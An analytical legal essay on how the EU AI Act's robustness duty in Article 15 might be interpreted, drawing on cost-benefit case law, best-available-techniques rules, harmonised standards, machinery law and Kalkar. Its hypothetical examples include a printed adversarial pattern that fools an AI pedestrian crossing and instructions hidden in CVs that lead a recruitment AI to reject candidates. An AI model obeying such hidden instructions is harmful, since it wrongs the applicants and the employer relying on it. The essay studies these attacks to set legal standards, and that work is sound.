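In *Michigan v EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that regulation is not "appropriate" if the agency ignores its cost. The Clean Air Act told the EPA to regulate hazardous emissions from power plants if it found this "appropriate and necessary", and the EPA made that finding without considering cost. It later estimated that compliance would cost $9.6 billion a year, while the benefits it could quantify from reducing those pollutants came to $4 million to $6 million. It also expected benefits worth tens of billions because the same equipment would remove other pollutants. The majority did not require a formal calculation and left the EPA to decide how to take cost into account. The dissenting judges agreed that cost matters, but thought it enough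 that the EPA had considered it later, when it set the emission limits.

### "Appropriate" beside "as possible" in Article 15

American judgments do not bind the EU courts in Luxembourg, but litigants can make the same arguments there. Article 15(1) requires an "appropriate level" of robustness, and *Michigan* supports the view that a level cannot be appropriate if nobody has considered what it costs. The German text strengthens this argument. German lawyers use the noun form of its word for "appropriate", "Angemessenheit", for the last stage of the proportionality test, in which a court weighs a burden against its purpose.

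The wording of paragraph 4 makes *Entergy* less helpful to providers. Scalia allowed costs to be compared with benefits partly because "minimize" need not mean the "greatest possible reduction". "As resilient as possible" is much closer to that phrase than to "minimize". A claimant can therefore argue that the AI Act allows cost to be considered where it says "appropriate" but not where it says "as possible".

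If so, a provider would have more freedom to consider cost when defending against outside attackers than when addressing ordinary faults, because the cost of a defence can reasonably count among the "relevant circumstances" in paragraph 5. This fits Nolte and colleagues' view that the duty on faults is stricter.

The AI Act's silence on cost can support either side. The majority in *Entergy* held that the statute's silence left the choice to the EPA. Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, inferred a prohibition, because Congress had expressly allowed comparisons of costs and benefits elsewhere in the same law. According to *The Supreme Court — Leading Cases* (2009), a Harvard Law Review commentary, the legal scholar Amy Sinden had already read an earlier judgment as resting partly on a presumption against considering cost where a law is ambiguous. The majority decided only that the EPA's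 reading was reasonable, under a doctrine of deference to agencies that the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024. The EU Court would have to decide for itself which reading of Article 15 is right.

### Whether the AI Act adopts the British test

In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, Fabian Teichmann argues that the Act already contains the British test. Risk specialists divide risks into three bands: intolerable risks, risks that people accept only if they are as low as reasonably practicable, and risks too small to need much attention. Teichmann places the Act's prohibited systems in the first band, high-risk systems in the second, and most others in the third. He concludes that the provider of a high-risk system must keep reducing risk until any further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to its benefits.

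The comparison describes the structure of the Act well. It also explains why Article 9 refers to an "acceptable" residual risk, which would make little sense if the law required safety regardless of cost. Teichmann also relies on recital 64, under which a provider's measures should be "proportionate and effective".

Proportionality, a general principle of EU law, supports a cost limit even without the recital. It forbids disadvantages that are excessive in relation to the aim, but it does not require costs and benefits to balance evenly. In *Fedesa* (1990), the EU Court upheld a ban on hormones in livestock farming and accepted that an important aim can justify even substantial financial losses for some traders. If proportionality makes cost relevant under Article 15, the test is therefore closer to gross disproportion than to an even balance.

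The textual objection to Teichmann is that the Act never uses the phrases "reasonably practicable" or "grossly disproportionate", while other EU laws mention cost explicitly. The General Data Protection Regulation lists "the costs of implementation" among the factors that determine how much data security a company must provide. The NIS2 Directive, on the cybersecurity of essential services, also refers to the cost of implementation. Both laws are older than the AI Act and deal with similar threats, so the omission may well be deliberate.

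Teichmann also weakens his case by equating "as far as possible" in Article 15(4) with both the British test and, in the same sentence, "technical possibility". These are different standards, as Asquith pointed out in 1949, and the choice between them decides whether the provider of the crossing can refuse defence B. EU medical-device law is also a precedent against him, because the Commission insisted that "as far as possible" there excludes economic considerations. Even HSE warns its staff that European directives may set a standard different from "reasonably practicable".

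The general principles of EU law and the sewage judgment therefore support a cost limit better than the wording of Article 15(4) does. A court that accepted such a limit would have good reasons to give safety more weight than cost, but no text that specifies how much more.

### The price of defences A and B

Most pedestrians the crossing misses are unharmed, because no car is near or the driver brakes in time. For simplicity, this calculation counts only the dangerous attempts, in which a miss would lead to an injury. If 1,000 pedestrians pass a pattern in a year and 1% of them would be injured if missed, there are 10 dangerous attempts a year. The calculation also assumes that an injury costs €0.5 million, including medical care, lost earnings and suffering.

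Without any defence, the system misses 20% of the ten pedestrians, and two people are injured each year. Defence A reduces this to 0.8, so it prevents 1.2 injuries a year:

10 × (20% − 8%) × €0.5 million = €0.6 million

A costs €1 million a year, so an even balance does not require it. With a disproportion factor of 3, the provider has to spend up to €1.8 million, so it must install A.

Replacing A with B prevents another 0.3 injuries a year, worth €0.15 million, and costs €9 million more. The extra cost is 60 times the benefit, far above any factor in HSE's guidance. If *n* is the number of dangerous attempts a year, a factor of 3 requires B only when

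*n* × (8% − 5%) × €0.5 million × 3 ≥ €9 million

which gives *n* ≥ 200. The table shows how the thresholds move with the factor.

| Disproportion factor | The provider owes A from | The provider owes B instead of A from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (even balance) | 17 attempts a year | 600 attempts a year |
| 2 | 9 | 300 |
| 3 | 6 | 200 |
| 10 | 2 | 60 |

A factor of 3 is HSE's upper figure for workers. Pedestrians are members of the public, so an inspector following the same rules of thumb would choose a factor between 2 and 10, depending on how high the risk already is. At ten attempts a year, the inspector would require A with any factor of 2 or more. For B, raising the factor from 2 to 10 lowers the threshold from 300 attempts a year to 60.

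The result also depends on what the provider compares B with. At 100 dangerous attempts a year, B prevents €7.5 million of harm compared with no defence. With a factor of 3, that justifies spending €22.5 million, more than twice B's price. But compared with A, B prevents only €1.5 million of harm, which justifies spending €4.5 million of the extra €9 million that B costs. If A is available, the second comparison is the right one, because it shows how much harm the extra money prevents. An authority that wanted to require B could make it look cheap by leaving A out of the comparison.

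The calculation should also include side effects and savings. If each of B's 1,825 needless stops a year cost drivers €100 in lost time and minor accidents, B would cost another €0.18 million, which hardly changes the result. HSE's guidance for major-hazard sites, *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, subtracts from a measure's cost any savings it brings the company. If A reduced the provider's insurance premium by €0.4 million, its net cost would equal the €0.6 million of harm it prevents, and even a test that gave cost and harm equal weight would require it.

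### When attackers change the numbers

Engineers developed these calculations for hazards such as rockfalls and gas leaks, whose frequency they can estimate from past accidents. But attackers choose their targets and copy one another, so the frequency of attacks can change suddenly. Suppose someone publishes a printable file of the pattern, and attempts jump overnight from 10 a year to 500. With a factor of 3, the provider owed only A the day before and now owes B, although neither the crossing nor the price of B has changed.

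The number of attempts also depends on the defence. If one city installs B, vandals may move to one that has only A. The calculation then counts an injury as prevented when it has happened elsewhere.

The success rates are just as unstable. If an adaptive attack raised the success rate against defence A from 8% to 18%, A would remove only 2 percentage points of risk. At ten attempts a year, it would prevent €0.1 million of harm, and the provider would no longer have to adopt it under a factor of 3. The provider's duty can therefore shrink when attacks get better at beating the defence, even though it grows when they become more frequent.

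Defences can also stop working sooner than physical equipment. Suppose A cost €3 million to buy and nothing to run. Over ten years it would prevent €6 million of harm, before discounting future years, so an even balance of cost against harm would require it. If attackers learned to defeat it completely after two years, it would prevent only €1.2 million, less than its price.

Defenders of the cost test can reply that uncertainty about frequency is a familiar problem. HSE recognises that companies often know little about how frequent an event is, and recommends a sensitivity analysis, in which they repeat the calculation with different assumptions. For the crossing, the provider might use scenarios of 10, 100 and 1,000 dangerous attempts a year. With a factor of 3, A is required in all three scenarios, but B only in the highest. The uncertainty therefore matters only for B, where the provider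 still has to decide how much weight to give the highest scenario.

One way is to estimate its probability. If the pattern spreads online in a given year with probability *q*, raising the number of attempts from 10 to 1,000, the expected number is

10 × (1 − *q*) + 1,000 × *q*

This reaches 200 when *q* is about 19%. An expert who put the probability at 10% would conclude that the provider may keep A, while one who put it at 25% would require B. With so little experience of such attacks, it would be hard to prove either wrong.

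An authority could avoid that dispute by giving the worst case a fixed weight as a matter of policy. In the same formula, *q* would then express how cautious the authority wants to be. If it considered only the worst case, B would prevent €15 million more harm than A, which would justify the extra €9 million under an even balance too. But somebody can always imagine a worse case. With enough imagined attempts, even the guard at every crossing becomes worth the money, and the cost test requires almost everything that a test of technical feasibility would.

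A more useful response is to prepare for the jump by monitoring the crossings and keeping B ready to switch on. HSE expects stronger controls when sound evidence shows that a hazard is more dangerous than people had thought. If this preparation cost €0.5 million a year, it might be required long before B itself, because it would prevent most of the harm in the scenario that makes B worthwhile. This works if B is software that the provider can activate in a day, but if B needs new cameras, most of the injuries could happen before they arrive.

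### Harm that has no price

Article 15 also protects fundamental rights, and the value of harm to them is uncertain. Suppose applicants hide instructions in their CVs, and an AI recruitment system wrongly rejects 50 better candidates a year as a result. If each loses €4,000 in earnings, the harm is €200,000 a year. A defence that costs €1 million a year costs five times as much as the harm, so the company would not have to adopt it even with a factor of 3, under which it must spend up to three times the harm. If the company adds €3,000 per person for the unfairness of the rejection, the harm rises to €350,000, and it would have to adopt the defence under the same factor. There is no obvious evidence for choosing €3,000 over €300 or €30,000.

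Leaving such harm out is also a choice to value it at zero. Stevens pointed out in *Entergy* that the EPA had once valued all the aquatic life its rules would save at $735 million a year. The figure fell to $83 million when the agency counted only the species that people catch, which were 1.8% of the total. A company makes the same kind of calculation when it counts an applicant's lost wages but not the harm of the discrimination itself.

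When benefits are hard to price, a gross disproportion test is easier to apply than an even balance of costs and benefits, because a court can often see that a cost is wildly excessive without putting an exact price on the benefit. Breyer thought the EPA could describe environmental benefits in words and still avoid absurd results. HSE likewise accepts that inspectors can settle many cases by judgement, without calculation.

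For some rights, however, even a generous disproportion factor is the wrong test. If attackers can make a recruitment system reject women, the company can hardly defend the weakness by showing that repairing it would cost eleven times the women's lost wages. The EU Court has repeatedly held that budgetary considerations alone cannot justify sex discrimination by a member state. Teichmann expects authorities to treat systematic discrimination as an unacceptable residual risk. If they do, the provider will have to repair the system or withdraw it, whatever the disproportion factor.

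## Possible as what the best systems already achieve

A court could avoid putting a price on injuries by looking at what other companies have achieved. On this reading, a level of resilience is possible if someone has already reached it. If the printed pattern fools a crossing in another city only 5% of the time, a provider whose crossing fails 8% of the time can hardly argue that 8% is the best possible.

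The comparison also limits the duty. The provider does not have to post a guard at every crossing day and night, because nobody else does. Cost still matters indirectly, because companies and cities mostly adopt what they find worth paying for. Environmental law has used such comparisons for decades and has rules for who counts as comparable, how to measure performance and who is excused.

### Best available techniques

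The EU's Industrial Emissions Directive of 2010 covers roughly 50,000 large installations, from power stations to pig farms. Each needs a permit with emission limits that reflect the "best available techniques", which the directive describes as the most effective and advanced stage of development that has proved suitable in practice. Article 3 defines each word:

- "Techniques" include the technology and the way the operator designs, builds, maintains, runs and closes the plant.
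- "Available" techniques are developed on a scale that lets the industry use them "under economically and technically viable conditions", considering costs and advantages. They may come from another country, as long as the operator has reasonable access to them.
- "Best" means most effective in protecting the environment as a whole, so a filter that cleans the air but pollutes a river may not qualify.

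Turning this definition into numbers takes several years for each industry:

1. The European Commission assembles a working group of national experts, companies and environmental organisations.
2. Plants complete questionnaires about their measured emissions, equipment, operating conditions and costs.
3. A Commission office in Seville compares the answers and identifies the techniques behind the best results.
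4. The working group discusses which techniques qualify and what range of emissions plants achieve with them in normal operation.
5. After a vote by the member states, the Commission adopts the ranges in a binding decision.
6. National authorities set limits in each permit that keep the plant's emissions within the range.

For example, the 2017 decision on large combustion plants gave a range of 65 to 150 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per cubic metre, as a yearly average, for the largest existing boilers burning pulverised hard coal. Operators may use any technique to meet the limit.

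An authority may allow higher emissions if the cost of meeting the range would be disproportionate to the environmental benefit. The disproportion must result from the plant's location, the local environment or its technical characteristics. An operator's lack of money is not enough.

A 2024 revision tightened these rules. Authorities had mostly set limits at the lenient end of the range, but they must now set the "strictest achievable" limit. The operator must analyse whether its plant can meet the strict end. The revision also introduced common rules for assessing disproportionate cost and requires authorities to review each exception regularly.

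If regulators treated pedestrian crossings this way, the working group would first have to decide whether defence B, at €3 million for each extra percentage point, is economically viable for the industry. If it is, the range might run from 5% to 8%. A provider with defence A could have stayed at 8% under the old rules, but under the new ones the authority would start from 5%, and the provider would have to show why its crossing cannot reach that level. A steep, icy street where B's needless stops cause collisions might justify an exception.

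Defence C would probably count as an "emerging technique", a separate category for novel methods that could outperform existing ones if someone developed them commercially. Operators may test such a technique under a temporary exemption from the usual limits, but they do not have to adopt it.

### The best performers under the American Clean Air Act

American law on hazardous air pollutants leaves less room for judgement. In an industry with at least 30 plants, the standard for existing plants must be at least as strict as the average emission level achieved by the best-performing 12% of existing plants for which the EPA has data. For new plants, the minimum is the level "achieved in practice by the best controlled similar source". The EPA considers cost only when deciding whether to demand more than these minimums.

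Large new or modified plants in areas where the air already fails federal quality standards must meet the "lowest achievable emission rate". This is the stricter of two limits: the strictest in any state's clean-air plan, unless the operator shows that nobody can achieve it, and the strictest that a similar plant has achieved in practice. The first can apply even if no plant has met it yet, because the operator has to prove that it is unachievable.

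In *Sierra Club v EPA* (1999), a federal appeals court considered what counts as achieved. The EPA had set standards for medical waste incinerators under a parallel section of the Act that also uses the best 12%. It based them largely on the limits in state permits and regulations instead of measuring what the best incinerators emitted. The Sierra Club objected that incinerators often emit much less than their permits allow. The court held that the EPA may estimate performance, but had not explained why permit limits were a reasonable estimate. It left the standards in force and sent them back to the EPA for a better explanation.

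The court also accepted that a level is achieved in practice only if the plant can maintain it under the worst reasonably foreseeable conditions, because the plant has to comply every day. For an AI system exposed to attackers, those conditions include an attacker who knows the defence. Defence C's 3%, measured only by its inventors, would fail this test. Defence B's 5% would pass only if it held under adaptive attacks on a working crossing.

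Two years later, in *Cement Kiln Recycling Coalition v EPA*, the same court held that the minimum must reflect what the best performers actually achieve, even if other plants with the same equipment do worse. It rejected the EPA's view that every plant with the right equipment must be able to meet the minimum.

These rules can be harsh on the crossing's provider. Suppose 50 crossings are in use, each with defence A or B and an exactly known rate. Six crossings make up the best 12%.

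| Crossings with defence B | Minimum for existing crossings | Minimum for new crossings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 8% |
| 1 | 7.5% | 5% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 5% |
| 6 or more | 5% | 5% |

As soon as one city buys B, defence A no longer meets either minimum, even if that city is rich or installed B outside a parliament building where it expects attacks. The provider would then argue that the crossing outside parliament is not "similar" to one in a quiet suburb, and the outcome would depend on how broadly the court defined "similar".

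### The German levels and the "generally acknowledged" state of the art

The AI Act sets a looser standard than either environmental law. Article 8(1) requires compliance "taking into account" the generally acknowledged state of the art. German law sorts such phrases into three levels, which the Federal Constitutional Court distinguished in its 1978 Kalkar decision on a nuclear reactor.

| German standard | What it demands | Typical use | Defence at the crossing |
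|---|---|---|---|
| Generally accepted rules of technology | what most practitioners accept and experience has confirmed | building work | A, if most specialists rely on it |
| State of technology | advanced methods whose practical suitability seems assured | industrial pollution | B, if it has worked at other crossings |
| State of science and technology | precautions that the latest scientific knowledge shows to be necessary | nuclear power | C, if its results hold up |

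The German version of Article 8(1) refers to the "allgemein anerkannter Stand der Technik". The phrase combines "generally accepted" from the lowest German category with "state of technology" from the middle one, so a German lawyer could place it in either. These categories would not bind the EU Court.

The medical-device standard ISO 14971 provides better evidence. Its 2019 edition defines the state of the art by consolidated findings of science, technology and experience. According to a note, this means generally accepted good practice, which need not be the most advanced solution. The note adds that it is sometimes called the "generally acknowledged state of the art". Tamponi and colleagues likewise understand the term as widely accepted good practice at a given time. "State of the art" therefore belongs between the lowest and the middle German levels, probably closer to the lowest.

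That does not make common practice sufficient under Article 15(4). The two provisions are consistent if Article 8(1) determines which techniques a provider must consider and "as resilient as possible" requires it to choose the most effective of them. Article 15(4) would then require defence B once specialists generally recognised that it works, even if most cities still bought A. Providers would not have to consider C until other researchers had confirmed it. But "taking into account" is weaker than "in accordance with", so a court could still expect more from a provider that knew of a better method.

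### What harmonised standards do

The AI Act leaves most of this detail to standards organisations. They write harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that the European Commission requested and cited in the EU's Official Journal. As the Commission explains in its request for AI standards, a system that conforms to a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements of Articles 9 to 15 that the standard covers. An authority that disagrees has to rebut this presumption. Following a standard is voluntary, but a provider that uses other methods has to show that they are adequate.

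The EU Court held in *James Elliott Construction* (2016) that harmonised standards are part of EU law, so the Court can interpret them. If a standard set a maximum attack success rate of 5% for crossings, that limit would, for most purposes, determine what "possible" means for crossings.

No such number exists yet. European Parliament Research reports that the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The only standard cited by October 2026, EN 18286 on quality management, took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The Estonian standards body EVS links EN 18286 to Article 17, which governs how a provider organises its work, so even a provider that follows the standard fully gains no presumption that its crossing is resilient.

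The robustness standard is furthest behind. Robustness and accuracy used to share a draft European standard, prEN 18229-2, which a guide by AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, still refers to. By July 2026, however, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), an overview from Luxembourg, listed prEN 18229-2 as a standard on transparency. Accuracy has moved to Part 4, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. Robustness is now Part 5. *AI trustworthiness framework*, by the German standards institute DIN, lists no draft of it and gives the project's starting date as 4 August 2026, sixteen months before Article 15 applies to the first high-risk systems.

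### The draft on cybersecurity

Work on a standard for attacks has advanced further. The draft standard prEN 18282, published as CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), is meant to support Article 15(5). It went out for comment in May 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* gives 12 January 2027 as the publication date. The Commission would still have to cite the standard before it gave any presumption of conformity.

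Under the draft, a provider first describes the system's circumstances, then identifies vulnerabilities and threats, assesses the risks, chooses measures and tests them. For each kind of attack in Article 15(5), the draft has separate clauses on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling it. The clauses on testing also cover how much the attacker knows.

The free sample of the draft contains no maximum attack success rate. The draft's scope refers to "objective criteria" for judging whether a measure achieves its goal, and a later clause, not included in the sample, is titled "Acceptance criteria". That clause could contain a number, but the draft's aim is a level appropriate to each system's circumstances, so the clause seems more likely to contain a procedure for providers to set their own thresholds.

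The standard lets a provider use an alternative where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", if the provider justifies the alternative in the technical documentation. This wording is close to the British "reasonably practicable". A provider could try to rely on it to refuse defence B because of its price, and if the Commission cited the standard, the presumption of conformity would support that argument.

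The draft also defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation", while Article 15(5) covers any input designed to make the model err. A printed pattern half a metre wide may not count as small, so a provider that tested only small changes could follow the definition and still fail to test for the attack that threatens its crossing.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional rule that lets AI standards skip the final vote if the consultation goes well. The committee then deals with the comments in the next version. This saves time, but the first edition may contain faults that people have already pointed out.

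The process is also less open than the one for industrial emissions, where environmental groups and national experts see the plants' data. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, reports that a complainant asked the Commission for the affiliations of the AI committee's experts and the minutes of one of its working groups. The Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (November 2026) called for more openness. If these experts in effect decide what "possible" means, both providers and victims have an interest in knowing who employs them.

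### Other texts a provider can use now

ETSI, one of the three European standards organisations, has published a European standard on AI security, EN 304 223. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026) records its adoption in Slovenia in January 2026. The standard sets baseline requirements for AI models and systems from design to retirement, such as assessing threats and testing before release, but it doesn't set a limit on attack success rates. Because the Commission has not cited it under the AI Act, following it gives no presumption of conformity with the Act, but a court could treat it as evidence of what the industry generally accepts. A provider that falls short of a baseline will find it hard to argue that it did everything possible.

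*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) translates the Act's requirements into checks that an assessor can carry out. Its only check for robustness to attacks is whether the provider has conducted adversarial testing. A system that failed against 90% of the attacks in that testing could still pass, so the check cannot be used to compare systems' results.

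If the standards are still delayed or prove inadequate, Article 41 allows the Commission to write common specifications itself. These would carry the same presumption of conformity as the standards and could include a numerical requirement.

### Standards that vary with use

Tamponi and colleagues doubt that general standards could set a useful level. They argue that the relevant disturbances, and therefore the right tests, depend on a system's use, data and type of model. They compare two medical systems that use neural networks to find disease in images. Researchers tested the first, which detects kidney cancer in tissue samples, with six kinds of attack at three strengths each. Tests of the second, which finds signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, checked whether a model trained on images from a Chinese hospital still worked on American ones. A single robustness score for "medical image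 classifiers" would mix resistance to attacks with performance on images from a different source.

The Commission's request to the standards organisations already asks for at least a range of technical options suited to different purposes, but its research centre wants a few general standards that are still "sufficiently prescriptive and clear". Tamponi and colleagues consider that combination hardly feasible. They propose general standards for principles and vocabulary, more specific ones for each field, and a repository of tests, benchmarks and good practice. The standards organisations would keep the repository up to date, and providers could use it to suggest methods and share experience.

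The proposal would bring AI closer to the Seville process, which also works industry by industry. It would help the provider of the crossing, who needs to know about printed patterns and gains nothing from advice on X-rays. But the more a test depends on context, the more freedom a provider has to leave out attacks its system would fail to withstand. The provider of the tuberculosis system could leave out altered X-rays, for example, even though someone might alter one for a reason such as deceiving an insurer.

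The repository would also depend on what providers volunteer, and they have more reason to report successes than failures. Environmental regulators, by contrast, can require plants to monitor and report their emissions. The AI Act offers a partial substitute by requiring providers of most Annex III systems to enter their instructions for use, which state the tested level of robustness, in an EU database. Systems for critical infrastructure, including the one for the crossing, go into national registers instead.

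### Why attack success rates are harder to compare than emissions

Even with complete data, robustness would be harder to compare across AI systems than pollution is across industrial plants. Engineers measure nitrogen oxides with the same standard method in Poland and Portugal, but an attack success rate depends on the threat model, which sets out what the attacker is assumed to know and be able to do. Attackers also adapt their methods to get past defences, whereas pollutants do not adapt to filters.

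Selecting the best results makes this worse. Suppose 50 providers sell crossings with the same true attack success rate of 10%, and each provider tests its own with 225 attempts. By chance alone, their results will differ, with a standard deviation of

√(0.1 × 0.9 / 225) = 2 percentage points

The six best results will average about 7%. The 12% rule would make that the legal minimum, although no crossing achieves it.

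Regulators can correct for chance by demanding larger tests or by adding an allowance for variability, as the EPA does in its own calculations. Neither remedy works if providers test against different attacks. If six providers test only against last year's attack patterns and report 1%, the rule makes 1% the minimum for everyone, and the providers that tested least thoroughly would set the standard for those that used adaptive attacks.

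A common laboratory could solve much of this problem by attacking every defence with the same team, budget and knowledge. RobustBench does something similar for image classifiers, but its later corrections show the method's limit. A coal plant that met its emissions limit last year can normally meet it again with the same filter. After a new attack, however, several companies may all be unable to reach a level of robustness they had genuinely achieved. If the attack raised B's rate from 5% to 30%, defence A could become the best available without improving. The laboratory would therefore need to date its comparison and repeat it often.

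Defining "similar" systems is also harder for AI. If the clean test record of Anthropic's Opus 5 browser agent counts as the best result for all agents, a small company whose recruitment assistant uses another model might have to switch to Anthropic's. Under EU environmental law, the question would be whether the company has reasonable access to the better technique, and it might, since Anthropic sells access to its models. But a browser agent's score does not show how well the same model would resist instructions hidden in CVs, so the company could argue that nobody has yet achieved that level of resilience in recruitment.

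### When the best system is weak

Comparing systems with the best existing ones can also discourage companies from improving. If no provider puts defence B on the market, 8% remains the best result achieved, and every provider saves €9 million a year. Carmakers have held back in this way. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, although all three had the technology. Daimler was not fined because it had revealed the cartel. A provider acting alone has a motive to install B first, since that can force its competitors to match it. Which motive is stronger probably depends on the number of competitors and how easily they can copy the defence.

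Even without collusion, the whole industry may be bad at resisting attacks. If A, B and C did not exist, every crossing would miss 20% of pedestrians standing beside the pattern, and under a purely comparative test, each crossing would count as "as resilient as possible".

Environmental law sometimes requires more than the best existing performance. Under Article 18 of the Industrial Emissions Directive, the authority must add conditions to a permit if a river or the air needs more protection than the best available techniques can provide. Article 9 of the AI Act, which requires the residual risk to be acceptable, may be an equivalent. An authority could agree that 20% is the best anyone has achieved and still find the danger to pedestrians unacceptable.

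## When no known design reaches the goal

Suppose the authority considers a crossing safe enough only if it misses at most 1% of the pedestrians who pass a printed pattern. Defence A misses 8%, defence B misses 5%, and defence C missed 3% in its inventors' own tests, so even the best of the three does not meet the limit.

Legislators and courts have dealt before with goals that no known design could reach. EU machinery law lets the manufacturer sell the design that comes closest to the goal. Under German nuclear law, the plant gets no licence. American air-pollution law set carmakers a deadline they did not yet know how to meet. AI providers will prefer a fourth answer, the old maxim that nobody is obliged to do the impossible.

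### Machines that only approach the goal

The safety requirements in Annex I of the EU Machinery Directive (2006/42/EC) are mandatory, but the annex's third general principle allows for cases where the state of the art makes it impossible to meet their objectives. The manufacturer must then design the machine, as far as possible, "with the purpose of approaching these objectives". For example, a chainsaw can't have a guard over the whole chain, because it then couldn't cut wood.

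According to the European Commission's *Guide to application of the Machinery Directive 2006/42/EC* (2024), what manufacturers must do when no known design reaches the goal depends on the state of the art, which has both a technical and an economic aspect. They must use the most effective means available at a reasonable cost, given the total cost of that type of machine and the risk reduction it needs, but they do not have to use solutions still at the research stage. The economic aspect comes from a recital that dates back to the first machinery directive, the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 89/392/EEC* (1989), which called for applying the requirements "with discernment".

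In medical-device law, the Commission read the same words, "as far as possible", to mean that cost cannot be considered, so each side in a dispute about Article 15 can cite the reading that supports its case.

If the machinery guide applied to the crossing, the provider could leave out defence C because it is still research. It would have to add defence B only if its cost of €10 million a year were reasonable compared with the total cost of such crossings and the risk that B removes. The 1% goal would still stand, but failing to meet it would not bar the crossing from use. The general principle also sets no minimum level of safety, so if the best crossing anyone could build missed 20% of pedestrians, an authority that wanted to stop it would have to use its separate power to act against dangerous products.

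### The new machinery rules on attacks

The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, replaces the directive on 20 January 2027. It keeps the general principle, now in Annex III, and adds rules on deliberate attacks. These rules matter for AI because Article 15 of the AI Act will not apply directly to AI in machinery.

Under Section 1.1.9, on protection against corruption, connecting another device to the machine, on site or remotely, must not create a hazardous situation. The manufacturer must identify the software and data on which safety depends and protect them adequately against accidental or intentional corruption. The machine must also collect evidence of any intervention in that software, legitimate or not.

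Under section 1.2.1, control systems must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties leading to a hazardous situation", where appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. One example is an attack on a robot arm that uses a camera to sort parcels. If a sticker can cause the system to misidentify a worker's hand as a parcel, putting up that sticker is such an attempt, at least once researchers have published the method. The rule doesn't cover a sticker that only sends parcels to the wrong town, because it endangers nobody.

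This is easier to satisfy than a duty to make the camera hard to fool. The manufacturer can add an ordinary safety sensor that stops the arm whenever a person comes within reach. The sticker can still fool the camera, but it no longer leads to a hazardous situation. Section 1.2.1 sets a similar fixed boundary for machines that learn, whose control systems must not cause actions beyond the machine's defined task and movement space.

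The rule also omits "unauthorised", a word that causes problems in Article 15(5). A visitor the factory has invited is still a third party, but a factory employee may not be.

If the Commission later copies "as resilient as possible" into the same annex, the general principle would presumably apply to that phrase too. The manufacturer would then have to approach, as far as possible, a level already defined as the highest possible. The repetition adds nothing, but a manufacturer could use it to argue that the guide's reference to reasonable cost applies.

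### Kalkar and the refusal of a licence

In 1972 German authorities granted a first partial permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar. This type of reactor can produce more nuclear fuel than it uses. A farmer who owned land within a mile of the site sued. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the operator could get a licence only if it took every necessary precaution in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology. An administrative court thought parliament should have set more concrete criteria for such reactors, and the case went to Germany's constitutional court.

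The Federal Constitutional Court upheld the law in *Kalkar Case 1* (1978). The judges accepted its open wording because rigid limits would hold back technical development and the protection of citizens. They read the statute as requiring the probability of an accident to be "as low as possible", and lower where the consequences would be more serious.

The Federal Constitutional Court held that the decision about which precautions a reactor needs must be based on science, and that the authority must refuse the licence if nobody can yet build one of them. The machinery rule is nearly the opposite: a manufacturer may sell a machine that falls short if the technology to do better doesn't exist yet.

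The judges did not demand certainty, though, because they thought a law excluding every danger would rule out almost any use of technology. Where experts can practically exclude an accident, all citizens have to bear the remaining uncertainty, which comes from the limits of human knowledge.

Providers of AI systems cannot count an adversarial attack they have already measured as part of that remainder. The remainder in *Kalkar* consists of accidents that the best available science regards as practically excluded. An attack success rate of 8% is a known weakness with a known frequency, so it cannot be attributed to the limits of human knowledge. The AI Act uses "residual risk" more broadly, for whatever risk is left after the required measures, so a provider that quotes *Kalkar* to support its residual risk is confusing two meanings of the term.

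*Kalkar* also concerned a possible nuclear disaster. Under its rule, the more severe a harm would be, the less likely it must be, so providers face a less strict standard when an attack can do little damage. It would be hard to justify holding a system that sorts job applications to the same standard as a reactor, but the comparison is much closer for an AI system that controls a dam or a chemical plant.

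The reactor's builders finished it in 1985, but the state government withheld the remaining permission, and the project ended in 1991 without the reactor ever operating. In 2016 the same court ruled that parliament could speed up Germany's exit from nuclear power in response to the Fukushima accident, even without new evidence that German reactors were dangerous. How much remaining risk a society accepts is therefore partly a political choice, which legislators can later change.

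### Forcing carmakers to invent

The US Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide emissions from new cars by 90% by the 1975 model year, and nitrogen oxide emissions by the same percentage a year later. Carmakers did not know how to do this in mass production. The penalty for selling a car above the limits was up to $10,000, more than most cars cost then.

A manufacturer could ask for one extra year if it had tried in good faith and effective technology was not available. William Ruckelshaus, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), refused the first requests. In *International Harvester v Ruckelshaus* (1973), a federal appeals court sent his decision back. Carmakers had to show that the technology was unavailable, but once they had produced such evidence, the EPA had to defend the reliability of its more optimistic predictions. The judges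 also weighed the risk that a wrong refusal might shut down car factories against the somewhat dirtier air that a needless extension would cause for a while.

Ruckelshaus then granted the extension, but set interim limits strict enough that most 1975 models carried a catalytic converter, which turns exhaust gases into less harmful ones. Congress and the EPA postponed the final limits several more times.

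| Pollutant | Original limit, grams per mile | Original model year | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | in force from 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | in force from 1981, with some waivers |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | relaxed to 1.0 from 1981; 0.4 phased in from 1994 |

Carmakers therefore missed every deadline, but they eventually reached all three figures, and they probably would not have tried as hard without them.

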